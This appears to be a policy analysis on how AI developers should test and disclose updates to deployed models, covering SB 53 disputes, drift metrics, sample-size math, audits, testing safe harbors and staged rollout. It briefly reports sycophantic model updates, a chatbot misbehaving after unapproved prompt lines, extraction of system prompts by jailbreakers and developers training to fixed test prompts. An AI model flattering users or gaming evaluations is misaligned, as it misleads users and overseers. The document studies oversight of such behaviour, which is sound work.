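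### How "substantial" has fared so far

There seems to be no public ruling on what "substantially modified" means. The disputes so far have been about whether OpenAI followed its own policies when it released new models, but they give some idea of how a dispute over an update would go.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it believed the model could not. The company conceded that its framework's wording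 was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report.

OpenAI explained what its rule meant in the document that announced the release. The explanation may well have been sincere, since a company can draft a rule badly. But a company deciding whether an update is substantial would also be interpreting its own rule when it already wants to release the update.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's new framework sets out risk tiers from one to three, but the company had published no tier for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's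 founder, told Fortune that companies may choose their rules but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through with it".

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations.

The texts partly support both sides. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and never plainly promises to publish a tier for every model. But SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, along with their results. OpenAI says in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss of control. If it did so for these three models, it should have published a summary, but Forlini found no section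 on loss of control in their system cards. The Midas Project has the better argument about the summaries, regardless of whether OpenAI had to publish tiers.

Only California's attorney general can bring a case, and Fortune's reports mention none. If one were brought, the court might not have to decide what "substantially modified" means, because all three models were new releases. An update such as the August 2026 revision of GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better test of the term, but OpenAI published safety results for it on the day of release, so there would be little basis for a lawsuit.

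### The case for narrow triggers

Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and companies need them for each new model. A full report under the EU Code includes the results of every relevant evaluation, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and any available reports from outside evaluators. OpenAI made seventeen changes to its text models and routing between June 2025 and October 2026, several as small as a shorter thinking time. Writing a full report for each change would take time away from testing the next major model, which is more likely to have a dangerous new ability.

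Regulators have limited capacity too. The chairs who led the Code's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 staff. If the office received a report on every change in a model's tone, it might overlook a change that affects safety. This is one reason the Code includes the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and lets companies reuse assessments that still apply.

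Broad triggers for new evaluations could make products less safe. If every change to a prompt required a full assessment first, OpenAI could not have patched GPT-4o on a Sunday night. Companies might save up small changes and release them together, which would make it harder to find the cause when something went wrong.

These arguments are convincing for full assessments but much weaker for automated tests, which don't need a biologist and can run overnight. A sycophancy test before the April 2025 update would not have taken resources from OpenAI's work on weapons risks. The Code already calls for lighter checks throughout a model's life, separate from full assessments. OpenAI says the release of an updated model is a suitable time for such a check, but it has not promised to run one.

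## What would versioned disclosure and re-evaluation triggers require?

Under current rules, developers mostly decide for themselves which updates are big enough to test or report. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing that judgment with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
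| Drift | Behavior changes beyond a threshold across a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | Someone changes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing rules, tools, computing budget per answer or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log a notice within a fixed time |

The two researchers designed these duties to fit the EU's rules, so the full evaluation is the one the AI Act already requires for models with systemic risk. The component trigger departs furthest from existing law because it covers changes that don't alter the model's weights and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is substantial.

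Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and describe them only as "defined" or "calibrated", without giving numbers. A regulator adopting the scheme would still have to decide which behaviors should count and how much drift is acceptable, which is the most contentious part.

The component list also omits model weights and usage limits. A developer could retrain a model without giving notice if the result stayed under the other two thresholds. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, without changing a prompt, classifier or router. Programs that run the model in a loop, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, become practical, and people use them for a political destabilization campaign and to steal trade secrets. A rule covering every change to the deployed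 system, with a short list of exemptions, would be harder to evade but would produce more notices.

### What a notice would have to identify

A notice is useful only if readers can match it to the system they are using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is a partial example. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in service at once, and the company labels them July and August. Month labels proved too coarse in October 2026, when OpenAI published safety documents for two separate updates to GPT-6 Luna and had to label the second with the full date, October 29.

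A single date may not be enough to show which version of a model a user had. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reproduces OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of a warmer GPT-5, in which the company warned that the change could take up to a day to reach everyone. Someone studying conversations from that day would need to know when the rollout began and ended.

The tests need version labels as well. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Its GPT-6 Astra card includes a log of changes to tests and corrected results. OpenAI could keep such a log for every update.

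A complete entry would give the snapshot's identifier, the dates of the rollout, the part of the system that changed, and the version of each test. It would also give the scores or state that the developer ran no safety tests. OpenAI's release notes usually do neither, so readers can't tell whether the company skipped the tests or didn't publish the results.

### Measuring drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging whole deployed systems, define drift as the probability that two consecutive versions handle the same request differently:

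*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorizing an action. In practice, a developer runs both versions on a fixed set of test prompts and measures the share on which they act differently. If they differ on 30 prompts out of 1,000, *D* is 3 percent. Abbas and colleagues use drift to find the requests that somebody should inspect. They don't treat it as a fault in itself, because an update may change the model's behavior for good reason.

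Language models answer with some randomness, so *D* is usually above zero even when the model hasn't changed. If a model declines a borderline prompt half the time, two runs of the same version will disagree on that prompt half the time. The developer should first run the old version twice to measure this baseline, then count only the drift above it.

*D* also doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers to 20 prompts out of 1,000 and the new version to 30. If the new version fails on the same 20 and 10 more, *D* is 1 percent. If it fixes all 20 and fails on 30 others, *D* is 5 percent. The rate of unsafe answers rises from 2 to 3 percent in both cases.

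Comparing each version only with the one before it would miss gradual drift. Ten updates that each change the model's behavior on 1 percent of prompts would all pass a 2 percent threshold, yet the last model could differ from the original on up to 10 percent. Also comparing each version with the one described in the system card would show the total change.

The test set has to be large enough as well. Suppose a developer wants to detect a rise in unsafe answers from 2 to 3 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise. The standard formula for comparing two rates is

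*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. This gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 prompts per version. With 500 prompts, the developer would catch the rise only about one time in six. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2 to 2.5 percent, would take about 13,800.

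The formula assumes that the two versions fail independently. If they answer the same prompts and mostly fail on the same ones, the developer needs only about 7.84 × *D* / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² prompts, where *D* is the share of prompts whose responses switch between safe and unsafe. If *D* is 2 percent, that is about 1,600 prompts.

Testing more categories further raises the number of prompts needed. OpenAI reported on thirteen categories of forbidden content in its October 2025 addendum. With a 5 percent false alarm rate in each, a developer that tested all thirteen would have a roughly even chance of at least one false alarm from an update that changed nothing. Bringing the overall rate back to 5 percent would take about 6,800 prompts per category, or 88,000 in all, by the first formula. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people can run that many overnight, but writing 88,000 good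 test prompts would cost much more than running them.

### Two updates under the three triggers

The warmer GPT-5 of August 15, 2025 would probably have set off the drift trigger if the developer measured wording, since the model had begun using phrases like "Good question". OpenAI would then have had to update its documentation, but it could have repeated what it said anyway, that the tone was warmer and sycophancy had not increased. A measure that recorded only whether the model answered would have missed the change, because warm and cool answers both count as answers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend scoring the content separately.

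The capability trigger probably would not have applied, because the change added no obvious ability and there is no sign that refusals changed much. It is unclear whether the component trigger would have applied, because OpenAI has not said whether it retrained the model or edited its instructions.

None of this would have exposed the model's weakness on emotional reliance, where it later scored about half as high as its October successor. A test set of any size would have missed the weakness if it had no questions on the subject, but a few dozen prompts on it would be enough to show a gap that wide.

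Even the right test questions might not have triggered a re-evaluation. Drift is measured against the previous version, so if the model launched on August 7 was just as weak, there was no change to detect. A minimum score for every version would have caught the weakness in either case, but Abraham and Bucknall's scheme doesn't include one.

Grok's revived instructions of July 7, 2025 are a clearer case for the component trigger, but only if software applies it. Nobody at xAI had meant to change the bot's instructions, so an employee filling in a form would have reported a routine code update. A program comparing the full text reaching the model with the last approved text would have found eleven extra lines as soon as the update went live.

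Blocking an unapproved prompt until someone had reviewed it would have prevented the incident. A public notice would have helped less, because with a one-day reporting window, xAI could have switched off @grok after sixteen hours and still filed on time.

The drift and capability triggers would have worked only if xAI had tested the whole bot, including its instructions, on the kind of hostile threads it encountered on X.

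### Auditors, customers and public logs

Under Abraham and Bucknall's scheme, the developer still runs its own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent auditors access to a company's private records and systems. The auditors would study governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review post-training, releases and incidents as they occur, and monitor API behavior and configuration automatically.

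Each certificate would name the model version, safety settings and deployment route it covers. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. Auditors would also check that the system they tested is the one in service, which outsiders cannot do today.

Brundage and colleagues run into the same difficulty as Abraham and Bucknall. Financial auditors have accepted thresholds for what counts as material, but there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should require recertification. The strongest audits they describe, which could rule out serious deception by the company, are not yet feasible.

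Customers can run narrower checks. Chishti and colleagues tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, grouped by risk. Code for authentication mostly held up from version to version, but tasks that required strictly formatted data often broke, a difference that one average score could have hidden. They want companies to hold back any version that fails their own tests.

Holding back a new version protects a customer only while the old one remains available. A customer using an alias may learn of a fault only after the new model has replaced the old one. Customers also can't tell whether a failure comes from new weights, a new filter or chance. Chishti's team chose the pass marks for its tests by intuition. People who use a chatbot directly have no such tests.

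Prompt logs are easy to publish, but they cover only the prompt. Even a log of the final text sent to the model, which would have shown the revived lines in Grok's prompt, wouldn't show a change to the weights or a classifier.

Someone also has to act on what these checks find. O'Brien and colleagues list five "deployment corrections" a developer can make:

- block particular users
- limit how much the model can produce
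- remove a capability or feature
- forbid certain uses
- shut the model down

They want developers to set the thresholds for these steps in advance, decide who has the authority to take them, and agree on fallbacks, such as the previous model or a human operator, with customers who cannot go without service.

O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the Andon cord at Toyota, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. A standing rule that any xAI employee on duty could switch off @grok might have saved several hours on July 8. Their plan was written for catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, so a company would need to write separate thresholds for hate speech or flattery.

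### A safe harbor for outside testers

Most developers' terms restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor alongside their triggers. It would protect third parties who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall compare the safe harbor to existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

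The commercial condition could exclude too many people. Brundage and colleagues expect some auditors to be for-profit firms, and a hospital that compares two models before buying one also has a commercial reason to test. Brundage and colleagues would instead protect auditors and safety researchers who follow established best practices, while keeping someone liable for any harm the testing causes. Judging testers by their conduct seems fairer than judging them by who pays them, and it would still exclude a rival that used "benchmarking" as a cover for copying a product.

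If testers had to notify the provider before testing, the provider could prepare for the test or send the tester's requests to a better model. Notifying the provider after the tests but before publication would avoid this risk and still give it a chance to correct errors. A useful safe harbor would also have to stop providers from closing testers' accounts, because testers who are protected from lawsuits still need access to the model.

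### The medical-device precedent

Abraham and Bucknall note that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for changes to approved products, though they don't claim that AI poses the same risks. The closest American precedent is the predetermined change control plan for medical devices.

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that the maker wants to keep retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorize planned changes in advance, as part of the device's original application. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalized in December 2024, the agency asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of the changes'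 benefits and risks.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and expects to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its plan might require the retrained version to find at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a specified set of scans. The company can release the new version under the plan, without another application, only if it passes. The company also can't use the plan to start selling the software as a tumor detector.

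This approach is attractive for AI developers because the company commits to a test and a pass mark before it knows the result. It would transfer well to narrow updates. Before changing the length of a model's answers, as OpenAI did with the o4-mini version it withdrew in June 2025, a developer could list the safety scores that must not fall and commit to rolling back the update if they do.

The analogy is much weaker for other updates. A scan either shows a bleed or doesn't, but a chatbot has no single intended use, and many of its answers have no agreed standard of correctness. The planned change also has to be specific, and OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it could not describe exactly how a new version's answers differed from the previous version's. That makes it hard to write a plan for a change in personality.

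The incentives also differ. A device maker writes a plan because it avoids a later application to the FDA. No American agency has to approve a chatbot before release, so a similar plan would not spare an AI company any application. Lawmakers would first have to create an obligation that companies want to avoid, for instance by requiring a published evaluation for every update except those that meet the terms of an approved plan.

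### Cost, gaming, secrecy and too many notices

Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their proposed re-evaluation triggers, which would raise compliance costs, expose companies to more audits, and take away some of the freedom that silent updates give them. Delays from re-evaluation would matter most in an emergency, such as when OpenAI patched GPT-4o's system prompt on a Sunday night.

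The component trigger would not have delayed that patch, because the notice comes after the change. For the capability trigger, regulators could let a company restore an earlier version or patch a live fault immediately and test the change afterward. This exemption would need a deadline for testing, or an emergency patch could stay in place untested for months. Only the capability trigger requires a full evaluation, which needs scarce experts, so most updates would need little more than computing time and a short written entry.

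If the tests never change, developers may train a model to do well on the test prompts while its behavior drifts elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly and letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. Brundage and colleagues also propose that companies promise not to keep auditors' prompts or train on them. Auditors could plant distinctive data in a test set to check later whether a developer had trained a model on it.

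New prompts make drift harder to measure because *D* requires both versions to answer the same questions. Each time testers change the set, they have to run the new prompts on the old version too, so developers would have to keep old snapshots available for testing even after customers stop using them.

Disclosure could also help attackers, who can look for ways around a classifier if they know its exact rules. But a notice can name the component, the date and the purpose of a change without publishing its contents, while auditors or regulators see the full text. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division between public summaries and unredacted reports. The case for secrecy is weaker for system prompts, because jailbreakers have repeatedly extracted them and some companies publish theirs. However, even a notice that a company had loosened its filter against weapons information would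 tell attackers when to try, so delaying that kind of notice seems reasonable.

Finally, developers may publish more notices than anyone would read. In October 2026 OpenAI listed the arrival of its GPT-6.1 Terra model in the same release notes as a new way to pay for ChatGPT in Vietnam. O'Brien and colleagues warn of a similar problem inside companies, where staff who receive too many alerts start to ignore them.

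If each notice named the affected snapshot and component in a standard format, software could do most of the reading. A hospital's system could ignore changes to models it doesn't use and rerun its own tests when a relevant notice arrived. Only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had a machine-readable changelog. Ordinary users need much less, perhaps a line in the app when the model's tone or safety behavior changes. OpenAI's known changes to ChatGPT's text models averaged about one a month between June 2025 and October 2026, which is few enough to read. A full component log would be longer, since it would include every small edit to a prompt or filter.

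### Staged rollout as the alternative

A developer could instead release each update to a small share of users, watch for harm, and expand the release only if the results are good. This tests the update on real conversations, so the developer doesn't have to predict every situation. OpenAI explained in its GPT-5.1 card that live measurements show how common a problem is and capture changes in user behavior, while its offline tests focus on conversations near the worst case.

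By the sample-size formula, detecting a 30 percent rise in a harm that occurs in one conversation in 10,000, as in the earlier example, would take about 2 million conversations with each version. At ChatGPT's scale, a release to 1 percent of users could produce that many within days. By then, the update would have caused the harm in about 60 extra conversations, compared with 3,000 in the full release. A small developer might never have enough conversations to detect the rise.

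This is a strong case for rolling out every significant update in stages, whatever the law requires. But a company can only monitor the harms it has decided to measure. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 went first to a small group of users, who liked it. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may also take longer to appear than a company is willing to wait.

A company also needs to decide before testing what to do if its offline and live results disagree, as they did on self-harm for GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, OpenAI could have set a rule to hold the rollout at 1 percent of users after a significant offline decline until it had explained the decline.

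Staged rollout does little for people outside the company. While it lasts, two people using the same model name can get different versions without knowing it. The developer would still need to publish a notice with the start date, the two versions and the share of users on each.
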